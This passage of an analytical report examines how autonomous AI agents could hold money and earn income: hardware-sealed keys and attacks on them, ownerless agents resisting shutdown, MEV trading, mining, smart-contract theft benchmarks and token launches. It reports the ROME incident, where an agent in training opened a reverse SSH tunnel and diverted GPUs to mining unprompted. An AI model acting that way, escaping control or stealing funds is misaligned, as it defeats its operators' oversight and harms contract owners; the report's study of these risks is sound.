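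3. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD built into the chip.
4. The stranger checks the signature against AMD's certificates and checks that the chip's firmware is up to date.
5. The stranger builds the program from its published source code, computes the measurement and compares it with the one in the report.

If everything matches, the stranger knows which program started on a genuine chip and which address belongs to it. However, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, note that even a program with a backdoor gets a valid report. If the code contains a command that sends all the money to the developer, only someone who reads the code will find out. And if the program consults a language model on another server, the measurement does not cover the model that makes the decisions.

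If a developer keeps the code secret, outsiders can't tell from the measurement what the code does. Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution in which a second AI model, also running in a TEE, reads the secret code and publishes a verdict tied to the measurement. They leave open whether this model could catch code written to deceive it.

Sealing the key makes it easy to lose. If the machine fails before the program has passed its key to another TEE, nobody can recover the money. Secret, a blockchain for private smart contracts, avoids this kind of loss by giving all its validators' TEEs the same master key, but an attacker who compromises any one of those TEEs can then expose the key.

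### The 2025 attacks

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract these secrets cheaply. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. On newer server chips, the same data stored at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. This design let manufacturers protect far more memory, but the repeated patterns reveal information.

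- **WireTap** took the attestation key from an Intel chip within 45 minutes, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers could then decrypt contract data across Secret and Phala, another blockchain network that relies on TEEs.
- **Battering RAM** used a board costing less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind it, says that the attack leaves no trace.
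- **TEE.fail** extended this type of attack to the newest generation of memory, again for under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, a conference summary of their work, compare this with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and then ran programs with no protection at all that still passed attestation.

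The manufacturers do not treat these results as faults to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because the product is not designed to protect against physical attacks. Intel gave the same reason after WireTap, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing chips with an update. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind attestation from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

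The obvious danger is that the host might read an agent's sealed key and take the agent's money. Less obviously, a developer with a stolen attestation key could present an agent as independent while keeping a copy of its private key, and customers who checked the attestation would find nothing wrong. Police who seized the server could try to use the same weakness to extract the agent's key, but they would have to switch the machine off to fit the interposer, so this would work only if the program restores its key after a restart.

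The main defense so far is to check where the machine is. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that a cloud provider or other organization sign a certificate for the unique number of each processor it manages. A customer compares the certified number with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds to the check. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes. Location checks are useful, but they make the customer rely on a named organization to keep intruders away from the machine.

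### Agents without an owner

Some writers expect sealed keys to produce agents that belong to nobody. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine an agent that supports itself with income earned on a blockchain and keeps running after its owner dies or loses the keys that control it. They call such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that go wild, because the agents keep their abilities but no one is responsible for them.

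The paper is a work of speculative design. It presents a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, and then describes ways to defeat it. In its scenarios, thieves forge proof of an owner's death to inherit valuable agents. Stricter checks bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to replace. Finally, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, sets up a fake human heir and inherits itself. These weaknesses are plausible, but nobody has observed an agent exploiting them.

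*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) claims that agents already pay for their own computing "with no human able to reach in and stop them", and cites Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that launch their own tokens. Allen and colleagues give a more cautious warning about "unstoppable autonomous agents". They say one could arise if someone deployed it on purpose, or if an ordinary agent escaped its restrictions and copied itself.

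The stronger claim is mistaken because an agent can control its money without controlling whether its program runs. The host can still switch off an agent whose key is sealed, because TEEs do not guarantee that a program will keep running. Asad and colleagues write, "Availability cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch."

An agent can reduce this risk by running copies on many hosts. Networks such as Akash let independent owners rent out their machines, so no single company can shut down every copy. Each new copy needs access to the money, so the program must check another TEE's attestation and then give it the key. Physical attacks matter most here, because on a network that anyone can join, a host may offer a machine just to extract the key. The key is safer if the agent accepts only machines in certified data centers, but with current hardware the agent cannot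 get that protection without depending on companies that the authorities can find and order to switch it off.

Access to a model is easier to secure, because an agent can run a model whose weights are public instead of relying on a company that can close its account. Recent Nvidia graphics processors can run AI models under TEE protection, and Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7 percent for a small model. The agent then needs a host that offers one of these expensive processors, and has to pay for it as well as an ordinary server.

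The agent also has to keep earning. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that websites can drop a feral agent, that stablecoin issuers can freeze its funds, and that the services that feed outside data to smart contracts can refuse to deal with it. But they write that a bankrupt agent only freezes, and that anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. That is true of a smart contract, whose code stays on the blockchain whether or not anyone uses it. An agent on a rented server can restart only if someone has kept its program and encrypted data and has hardware that can unlock the key. If the host has erased the disk and no other copy exists, nobody can spend the money at the agent's address, including any sent to revive it.

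## Income from trading bots, transaction ordering and mining

An agent that pays for its own server needs income, preferably from a source that requires no client and no account on a platform that checks identities. Simple bots have earned money this way on Ethereum since at least 2017. Their main source is maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Operators who look for this profit, usually with automated bots, are called searchers.

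### From a pending trade to a validator's payment

Most validators no longer choose the transactions in their blocks. They sell the job through a system called MEV-Boost to specialists known as block builders. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) puts the builders' share of blocks at 34 percent in late September 2022 and over 90 percent by that December. A searcher's profit now depends on two auctions, which repeat every 12 seconds:

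1. The searcher's bot watches pending transactions, liquidity pools and exchange prices. It notices, for instance, that a large pending trade will push a pool's price out of line.
2. The bot simulates its response on a copy of the ledger to see what it would earn after fees.
3. It puts its transactions into a bundle, a fixed sequence of one or more transactions, and adds a bid for the builder. It can send the bundle to several builders to improve its chances, as *Boost+* (2026) explains.
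4. Each builder assembles the most valuable block it can from bundles and ordinary transactions. When several bundles go after the same opportunity, the highest bid normally wins.
5. The builders then bid against each other for the right to supply the block. The validator signs the block with the highest bid and collects the payment.

A searcher doesn't have to prove its identity to send a bundle, and a losing bundle normally costs nothing because the builder leaves it out of the block.

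One standard opportunity is arbitrage, which means buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If both trades are on the same blockchain, a bot can combine them in one transaction that cancels itself unless it makes a profit. Another is the backrun, a trade placed directly after someone else's large trade to profit from the price change it caused.

Liquidations happen in DeFi lending, where borrowers deposit cryptocurrency worth more than their loans. If the deposit loses too much value, the lending contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and receive the same value from the deposit, plus a bonus. With a 5 percent bonus, a bot that repays $5,000 of a loan backed by ether gets $5,250 worth of ether.

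A sandwich takes money from another trader. Suppose a user publicly submits a trade of 20,000 USDC for ether in a pool that holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fees. The user would get 9.90 ETH. If a bot spends 20,000 USDC on ether first, the price rises and the user gets only 9.71 ETH. The bot then sells its ether for 20,396 USDC, making a profit of 396 USDC. The user could have avoided this by setting a stricter price limit or by sending the trade privately to a builder.

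### One arbitrage in numbers

Take the same pool before any of these trades, when its price is $2,000 per ETH, and suppose that ether sells for $2,100 on an exchange. The bot should keep buying until the pool's price also reaches $2,100, because until then each extra bit of ether costs less than it will sell for. The product of the pool's two balances must stay at 2,000,000,000, so the pool ends with

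x = √(2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,100) ≈ 975.9 ETH

y = √(2,000,000,000 × 2,100) ≈ 2,049,390 USDC

The bot buys about 24.1 ETH for about $49,390 and sells it on the exchange for about $50,610, making a gross profit of about $1,220.

Other bots can do the same calculation. If competition forces the winner to bid 90 percent of the profit, the builder gets $1,098 and the searcher keeps $122. A pool trading fee of 0.3 percent would by itself cut the gross profit to about $1,076, even if the bot adjusted the size of its trade.

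The searcher also takes a risk, because it usually sells on the exchange only after a block has confirmed its purchase. If ether falls by a little over $5 (about a quarter of a percent) before the sale, the $122 is gone. The trade requires nearly $50,000 in capital and an account at an exchange. An agent that cannot pass an exchange's identity check would be mostly limited to trades that begin and end on a blockchain.

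### How the profits shrank

In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues introduced the term MEV, which then stood for "miner extractable value" because miners still ordered Ethereum's transactions. They found that bots had made at least $6 million from the simplest kind of arbitrage. In one case from November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably by mistake. Two bots spotted the offer and sent 85 competing transactions within 14 seconds, offering higher and higher fees. The winner took in about $267 and paid about $5 in fees, while the loser paid about $1.50 for a failed attempt.

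The researchers had run their own bot in 2017. It captured 58 percent of the opportunities it pursued, and they estimated that such a bot could make about $2,500 a day. After they published their findings, other bots soon outcompeted it. Even so, the winning bots in their 2019 data kept a median of 65 percent of the revenue.

*Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million MEV transactions on Ethereum from September 2024 to August 2025. Searchers paid builders $101.3 million of the $168.5 million total value, or 60 percent.

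| Type | Transactions | Total value | Median value | Average share bid | Share of total value bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 890,967 | $66.5 million | $3.01 | 95% | 87% |
| Arbitrage | 915,194 | $52.6 million | $3.15 | 67% | 35% |
| Backrun | 405,701 | $28.2 million | $2.28 | 76% | 65% |
| Liquidation | 4,759 | $21.2 million | $157.30 | 68% | 33% |

The last two columns differ because searchers kept far more from some of the very largest trades. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) found in the same data that the top 1 percent of transactions held 68 percent of the value. A searcher who misses those transactions competes for opportunities worth about $3 each.

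Builders pass much of their income on to validators. The data company EigenPhi estimated that validators received 72 percent of MEV in early 2023. The builders' share can also be large. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that the builder Titan made $92.4 million in 19 months. By May 2026, Titan was building about half of all Ethereum blocks.

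Wu and colleagues studied arbitrage between exchanges and on-chain pools, the type in the worked example. They estimate that 19 searchers took $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025. Three searchers took 73 percent of this, and their share had risen to about 90 percent by early 2025. Two of the three belong to the same business as a block builder, and the third appears to have an exclusive arrangement with the builder Titan. Even these three made a median profit of under $2 per trade. Some smaller searchers kept more of each trade, but they lost market share and several left. One searcher lost about $180,000 because it paid Titan more than its trades earned.

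In *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, Sarenche and Liu (2026) analyzed 855 arbitrage contracts that traded on Ethereum in 2023 and together made $8.88 million in profit on $37.79 million in revenue. The largest group of weak performers, 616 contracts, had a median profit of two cents per transaction. The paper's percentages imply that this group made roughly $79,000 in total, or about $130 per contract for the year. The figure per searcher would be higher because some searchers run several contracts, but the data include only successful trades and leave out server and development costs.

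Nine contracts did much better by waiting for rare opportunities, with a median profit of $562 per transaction. But Sarenche and Liu picked out this type of contract by its results, so the figure is weak evidence of what a newcomer copying the strategy would earn.

A searcher also has to trust the builder, who can read a winning bundle, copy it and keep the profit. If the builder could capture a fraction γ of an opportunity worth v by copying, the searcher can remove the incentive to copy by bidding at least γv. Adadurov and colleagues estimate γ at 0.74 for on-chain arbitrage, so the searcher would have to bid at least $740 for a $1,000 opportunity. They infer γ from the pattern of bids and did not observe any copying. Trusted computing hardware can help keep bundles secret from the builder's staff, and Allen and colleagues report that it is now involved in building nearly half of Ethereum's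 blocks.

AI may help with the bidding. *Open vs. Sealed* summarizes work by Seoev and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a bidding agent for auctions on Polygon, another blockchain. Competing against existing searchers, the agent captured 49 percent of the available profits. This is the best evidence that a newcomer could compete, but bidding well helps only a searcher who has already found the opportunity and can reach the auction in time.

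### Language models as traders

An MEV bot has to act within seconds, which suits fast, specialized code better than a large language model. A language model can write such code, or it can trade more slowly by predicting which prices will rise.

The largest trial with real money ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), users funded 3,505 accounts, each traded by its own agent based on the Qwen3-235B model. The agents traded ether against 12 memecoins, tokens bought mostly as a joke or a gamble, and showed no ability to predict price movements. A second group of agents traded from June to August on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000. They lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders.

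Model costs further raise the return an agent needs to break even. In the first trial, the agents called the model 7.5 million times, or about 2,140 times per account. At an assumed one cent per call, that is $21 per account, so an agent trading $500 would have to gain more than 4 percent in three weeks to cover its model calls.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports more positive results. Agents trading live in cryptocurrency and stock markets often beat buying and holding. One agent gained 39.66 percent on ether in one setup but lost money on bitcoin. Another gained 21.91 percent on Tesla shares with one language model and lost 38.72 percent with a different one.

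*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on past US stock data from a rally, a bear market and a crash. Beta is the return from moving with the market, and alpha is the return from skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so differences of that size could easily be luck. The agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the news. Agents that earn only beta will do well in a rising market and lose money in a falling one.

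Several of these trials used models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models may trade better, but competitors can rent them too, so prices will soon reflect any advantage they provide.

### Mining

Mining turns computing power into money without customers or trading skill. Bitcoin miners repeatedly change a number in a proposed block and compute its hash until the result falls below a target. Whoever succeeds first adds the block and receives new coins plus fees. The network adjusts the target so that this happens about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and each block currently creates 3.125 bitcoin. A miner with computing power h on a network with total power H can expect to earn, before fees,

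(h ÷ H) × 144 × 3.125 = 450 × h ÷ H bitcoin per day

A miner with one millionth of the Bitcoin network's computing power would earn an average of 0.00045 bitcoin a day, or $27 at $60,000 per bitcoin. A miner that small could wait decades to find a block alone, so most small miners join pools that share the rewards in proportion to the work each member does.

An agent needs only an address to receive mined coins, but mining is a poor business if the agent pays for its hardware. Bitcoin miners use chips built for mining and seek out cheap electricity. Ethereum ended mining in 2022, so graphics processors (GPUs), which also run AI models, can mine only smaller coins. If mining on rented GPUs reliably earned more than the rent, their owners could mine on them instead, and the extra competition would reduce each miner's income. Mining is more attractive when somebody else pays for the hardware,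 which is why criminals have long installed mining software on other people's computers.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an AI agent that did something similar during its training. The team built the agent, ROME, as an open-source tool for programming and other computer tasks. ROME was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks, software scored the attempts, and training strengthened the behavior that led to high scores. It could run commands inside sandboxes, which are closed-off environments with restricted network access.

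Logs from the training of an AI agent showed that the agent had itself started commands that probed the internal network and produced traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in different training runs. When the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records, the suspicious traffic always matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

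In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Firewalls mainly block incoming connections. A reverse tunnel gets around this because the inside machine opens the connection, and the outside machine can then send commands back through it. The agent also diverted GPUs from training to mining. The team says that no prompt asked for tunneling or mining and that the tasks required neither.

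The team calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" suggests that mining served some further goal, but the team does not identify one. Mining would not have raised ROME's score, which depended on completing the task. The agent may instead have been imitating its training data, which drew on about a million code repositories and on terminal sessions from developer forums, and could well have included mining instructions. A task might also have led it to install software with a hidden miner, although the team's account of the logs makes this less likely. The agent's reasoning from these episodes might help decide between these explanations, but the team has not published it.

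The team also does not name the coin, the amount mined, the owner of the receiving address or the machine at the other end of the tunnel, so it is unclear whether the agent earned anything or controlled a wallet. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* overstates the team's account, which does not report that the model copied itself out of Alibaba's servers. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios' request for comment. The team later created training examples in which ordinary tasks contain security traps and the agent avoids them.

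### A newcomer's prospects

A new agent should not expect steady profit from any of these activities. The $130 that the weaker arbitrage contracts made on average in 2023 would pay for five and a half days of running a model at the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues quote. An agent that writes excellent code might find a neglected opportunity on a smaller blockchain, and a single large liquidation could cover its costs for months. But rivals can see a profitable trade on a public ledger and copy it, as Daian and colleagues learned with their own bot. The agent would also need enough savings to cover its costs until its next profitable trade.

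## Stealing from flawed smart contracts

Theft is another source of income that requires no customers, and one theft can bring in more than years of arbitrage. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) compiles 541 attacks on smart contracts between 2020 and 2026. The median theft was $49,000, enough to run a model for more than five years at $1 an hour. The mean was $2.1 million because a few thefts were very large, including one of $513 million.

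An error in a smart contract's code can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds directly, whereas someone who breaks into a company's web server usually still has to find data worth selling or a victim willing to pay a ransom. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programs run by Anthropic and the training organization MATS, give the example of Balancer, a trading service that lost over $120 million in November 2025 because of a rounding error in its code.

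Attackers can also study a contract before attacking it. In Huang and colleagues' collection, 425 of the 541 contracts had published source code. Attackers can copy the current state of the blockchain to a private computer and test attacks there until they find a profitable one, without risking money or alerting anyone.

Repairing a flawed contract is harder. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that a contract's owners may be pseudonymous and have no way to receive warnings. Even an owner who is warned often cannot change the code, since only 153 of the 541 contracts used a design that allows replacement.

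### SCONE-bench

In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of how much AI agents could steal from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the researchers restored a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time, so no real money was at stake, and gave an agent an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 ether more than it started with, or 0.1 BNB on the blockchain where BNB is the native coin.

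Ten models, with eight tries each, together stole $550.1 million in simulated funds from 207 of the contracts (51 percent). The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at the 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

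Two flaws account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. The other 17 total about $370,000, an average of $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues also report that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but a trend that depends on so few contracts is a poor basis for a forecast. The success rate on thefts from after the training cutoff is better evidence of progress. It rose from 2 percent to 56 percent in a year.

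### A search for unknown flaws

Every contract in the main test had a known flaw. A thief usually has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one, so the researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts launched on BNB Smart Chain over six months of 2025. They kept only tokens with recent trades, published source code and at least $1,000 in liquidity pools, which left 2,849.

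Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476. Such a search makes money if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that a contract yields a theft, V is the average amount taken and c is the cost of checking one contract. Here p × V is 2 ÷ 2,849 × $1,847, or about $1.30, and c is $1.22. The difference of about 8 cents per contract adds up to a profit of $218. A thief who lost 6 percent of the takings to other costs would have made nothing.

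Such opportunities can disappear quickly on the real blockchain. The developers of the first contract did not respond to a warning, but an anonymous volunteer moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract, and four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

The $3,694 works out to about $142 a week over the six months in which the contracts appeared, before model costs. An agent could also search other blockchains or older contracts. Searching is getting cheaper, since the amount of text that Claude models had to process per successful attack fell by about two-thirds in under six months. But rival thieves and developers benefit from the same savings.

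### Conflicting results from later tests

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It uses 117 flaws from 40 security audits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, a model about six months older. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives lower best scores for finding flaws (45.6 percent) and fixing them (41.5 percent).

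OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, replied that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. Its researchers also found that four supposedly severe flaws cannot be exploited. OpenAI notes that the attacks ran on a local blockchain, without the other contracts and balances found on a real one.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent made a profit in any of 110 attempts. Agents in SCONE-bench succeeded on more than half of the recent thefts, but they started with a million ether or BNB, received a list of token balances and had eight tries. Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves.

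In CyberChainBench, released in June 2026, Huang and colleagues gave their agents a different kind of help. When the task was to exploit a contract, they told the agent in advance which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was. Across 200 cases, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, matched an average of 43.7 percent of the original thief's profit in each case.

| Test | Cases | Help for the agent | Best result at exploitation |
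|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, recent thefts | 34 real thefts | Source code, balances, large starting sum | 19 thefts, by three models combined |
| EVMbench | Selected flaws from audits | Clean local blockchain | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 real thefts | No hints | No profit in 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench | 200 real thefts | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the original profit, on average |

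GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in total. A thief could not expect anything like that return, because most of the cost of the search by Xiao and colleagues came from contracts where the agent found nothing. Huang and colleagues also switched off the models' safety filters where they could, so the models might refuse an ordinary customer's requests. Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell from 44.9 percent on older thefts to 38.8 percent on those from 2025 onward, which suggests that memory explains only a small part of its success.

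The best agents repaired far fewer contracts than they exploited. GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in 23.4 percent of 94 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9 percent of them, but nearly always by breaking the contract for legitimate users too.

The strongest current models would probably do better on all of these tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" over earlier models at writing attacks on software in general.

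### Has AI taken part in real thefts?

A theft leaves the same kind of record on the blockchain whether a person or an AI agent planned it, so investigators need other evidence to tell which. After the Balancer theft, the security firm Halborn reported signs that the attacker had used a language model as an assistant, according to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*. The model may only have helped a person write code, so these signs do not show that an agent found the flaw or carried out the theft.

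The evidence for 2026 is also thin. DL News reports that one expert considered AI a likely factor in the $26 million theft from Truebit, another DeFi service, but nobody had confirmed it. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told the outlet that attackers were probing thousands of contracts within minutes, in patterns "consistent with AI-driven automation". Simple scripts can do this too, and Ajayi himself referred to "scripted or agent-driven" probing.

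In the largest theft of the year, hackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that the FBI blames North Korea, and that security experts believe its hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. If so, AI is helping human thieves manipulate other humans, which the contract tests do not measure.

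Evidence that attackers used AI varies in strength. By mid-November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 reported cyberattacks of all kinds since 2023, with AI use confirmed in 146, strongly indicated in 110 and suspected in 33. It classifies only 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. Truebit would be a suspected case at most under its definitions. The count covers only published reports, so it would miss successful thefts in which the thieves left no trace of their AI tools.

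### Flawed code and stolen keys

Thieves don't need to find a flaw in the code if they can steal a private key or trick someone into signing a payment. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security firm CertiK recorded losses of $268.2 million in November 2026. Eleven wallet breaches cost $207.6 million, or 77 percent of the total, and six further thefts of private keys cost $22.1 million. The 34 incidents that CertiK classified as exploits cost only $21.5 million.

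The largest entry distorts this comparison. CertiK assigned $133 million to an attack on the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, in which money was transferred from the bank's own account without authorization. CertiK must have counted it as a wallet breach, since all the other categories together come to less than $133 million. Excluding it narrows the gap, but the other ten wallet breaches still account for 55 percent of losses, compared with 16 percent for exploits.

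Two attacks in September took about 20 times as much as all of November's exploits. Rekt, a site that documents cryptocurrency thefts, reports that one attacker used a software flaw to drain $320 million from Liquid Network, a blockchain connected to Bitcoin. Another attacker inflated the price of a token on Tectonic, a lending service, and borrowed $120.4 million against it.

*EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that flaws in smart contracts cost $3.6 billion in 2025. That looks too high, because the attacks that Huang and colleagues collected from 2020 to 2026 total only $1.1 billion. Their collection is incomplete, but the gap is large enough that the estimate may well include thefts with other causes.

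The two kinds of theft require different abilities from an agent. SCONE-bench leaves out stolen keys and deception, so its results are weak evidence of whether an agent could persuade an exchange employee to open a malicious file. An agent that cannot deceive people may still be able to steal from a contract, because no employee is involved.

### What defenders can do

A developer can use AI to look for flaws at a much lower cost than a thief can. In the SCONE-bench search, checking one contract with GPT-5 cost $1.22, while finding a vulnerable one cost $1,738. The developer already knows which contract to check, and can check it before anyone deposits money in it.

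A thief has an advantage over a defender because the thief needs to find only one flaw, not all of them. Suppose a contract has three serious flaws and an agent has an independent 45 percent chance of finding each. The agent finds at least one 83 percent of the time, but all three only 9 percent.

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes an experiment with eight projects that the security firm Dedaub had already audited. On the six written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the typical agent found 45 percent of the serious flaws, up from 23 percent in June 2026. The newer models in the test included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The six projects contained only 22 serious flaws, so the percentages are rough.

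Across all eight projects, the agents also found 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's human auditors had missed. A single request to a leading model cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, while Dedaub's most elaborate system cost about $756. Mansouri concludes that AI should assist auditors but not replace them, though Dedaub sells audits and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The independence assumed in the example does not hold when both sides use the same model. A developer who scans the contract first will remove the flaws that the model finds easily, leaving fewer for a thief who runs it later. The danger returns with each better model, especially for old contracts whose code nobody can change.

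AI can also introduce flaws. In February 2026 a DeFi service lost $1.78 million after its code valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Live Bitcoin News reports that the auditor Pashov blamed code written by Claude Opus 4.6. The project's records listed Claude as a co-author of the changes, but the developers were still responsible for checking them.

An agent could report a flaw instead of exploiting it and collect a bug bounty, a reward that some projects pay for such reports. Liang and colleagues built an AI system that reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks, with $116.2 million in simulated revenue. It also found 16 new flaws that developers confirmed, which helped protect $70.6 million, and earned $2,900 in bounties, or about $181 per confirmed flaw. Some bounty programs check the recipient's identity before they pay.

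### Why simulated profit overstates income

An agent has no competitors in a simulation, but on a live network a rival bot or a block builder may copy its transaction and take the money first. The agent also competes with thieves and volunteers looking for the same flaws, any of whom may empty a contract before the agent reaches it.

Each SCONE-bench agent received a million ether, which would cost about $2 billion at $2,000 per ether. A real agent could borrow large sums without owning much, because some DeFi services offer flash loans, which need no collateral as long as the borrower repays within the same transaction. But it could borrow only what lenders have available.

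Thieves often cannot keep what they take. Rekt reports that the operators of Cronos, the blockchain Tectonic runs on, reversed 10,961 blocks and recovered $111.2 million. That left the attacker with $9.19 million, or about 8 percent of what was stolen. The person who drained Liquid Network returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept roughly 598.5, or 15 percent. Selling stolen tokens can reduce the proceeds further.

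White reports in *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* that an attacker took $3.8 million in October 2026 from Near Intents, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains. The service announced, "We have identified you, sir", and the attacker returned everything the next day. The threat of exposure would also work on a person who used an AI agent to steal, but not on an agent acting on no one's behalf, because there would be no person to identify.

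## Raising money by launching tokens

An agent with nothing else to sell can create a token and sell it. The best-known site for this is pump.fun, which runs on the Solana blockchain and lists mostly memecoins. A creator needs an address, a few dollars' worth of SOL (Solana's own coin), a name and a picture. The site's smart contract then creates one billion tokens and opens trading almost immediately.

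Software can call the contract directly instead of using the website. Marino and Juels point to a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent built with ElizaOS, which launches memecoins, manages the money in their pools and runs publicity campaigns. Making a token takes almost no skill, so the hard part is finding buyers.

### How the price is set

An ordinary liquidity pool needs a deposit of money before anyone can trade, and a creator without funds can't provide one. Pump.fun gets around this with a bonding curve, a formula that sets a token's price from the amount buyers have paid in so far. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, describe the terms that applied in September 2025. (Their lead author is Giulio Marino, not the Bill Marino who wrote with Juels.)

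The formula is the constant-product rule of an ordinary pool, x · y = k, except that the contract starts as if it already held 30 SOL:

x = 30 SOL, y = 1.073 billion tokens, k = 32.19 billion

The price of a token is x/y, which equals x²/k, so doubling x quadruples the price. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives the same formula. Part of y is imaginary too, and the contract can sell only 793.1 million tokens this way.

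Once buyers have paid in 85 SOL more than sellers have taken out, x reaches 115 and the token "graduates". The contract puts the 85 SOL and the remaining 206.9 million tokens into an ordinary liquidity pool. By then the price is about 14.7 times its starting level, or (115 ÷ 30)².

Every trade on the curve carries a 1.25 percent fee. The platform keeps 0.95 percent and the creator gets 0.3 percent. After graduation, the creator's share falls from 0.95 percent to 0.05 percent as the pool grows.

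### Money paid in, market value and takings

Suppose an agent launches a token and immediately buys some of it for 2 SOL, with SOL at $200, the price Marino and colleagues use for September 2025. The agent gets 67 million tokens, or 6.7 percent of the supply. Strangers then start buying. Before fees, the amounts are as follows:

| Moment | Money paid in | Quoted market value | What the agent could get by selling |
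|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent's purchase | $400 | $6,362 | $400 |
| After strangers pay in 28 SOL | $6,000 | $22,367 | $1,333 |
| Just before graduation | $17,000 | $82,200 | $4,446 |
| Just after graduation | $17,000 | $82,200 | $4,161 |

The quoted market value is the latest price multiplied by all one billion tokens. At a market value of $22,367, nearly half of those tokens are still unsold, and the holders would receive $6,000 in total if they all sold.

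At that point the agent's tokens are worth $1,500 at the quoted price, but selling them all pushes the price down, so the agent receives $1,333, for a profit of $933. The strangers paid $5,600 and can now get back only $4,667, so the agent's profit came entirely from them.

The agent would pay about $22 in fees on its two trades and receive about the same amount from its share of the fees on everyone's trades. It would be difficult for an agent to cover its costs from that share alone. A model that costs $1 an hour costs $168 a week, so an agent earning 0.3 percent of trading volume would need $56,000 of trading every week to pay for it.

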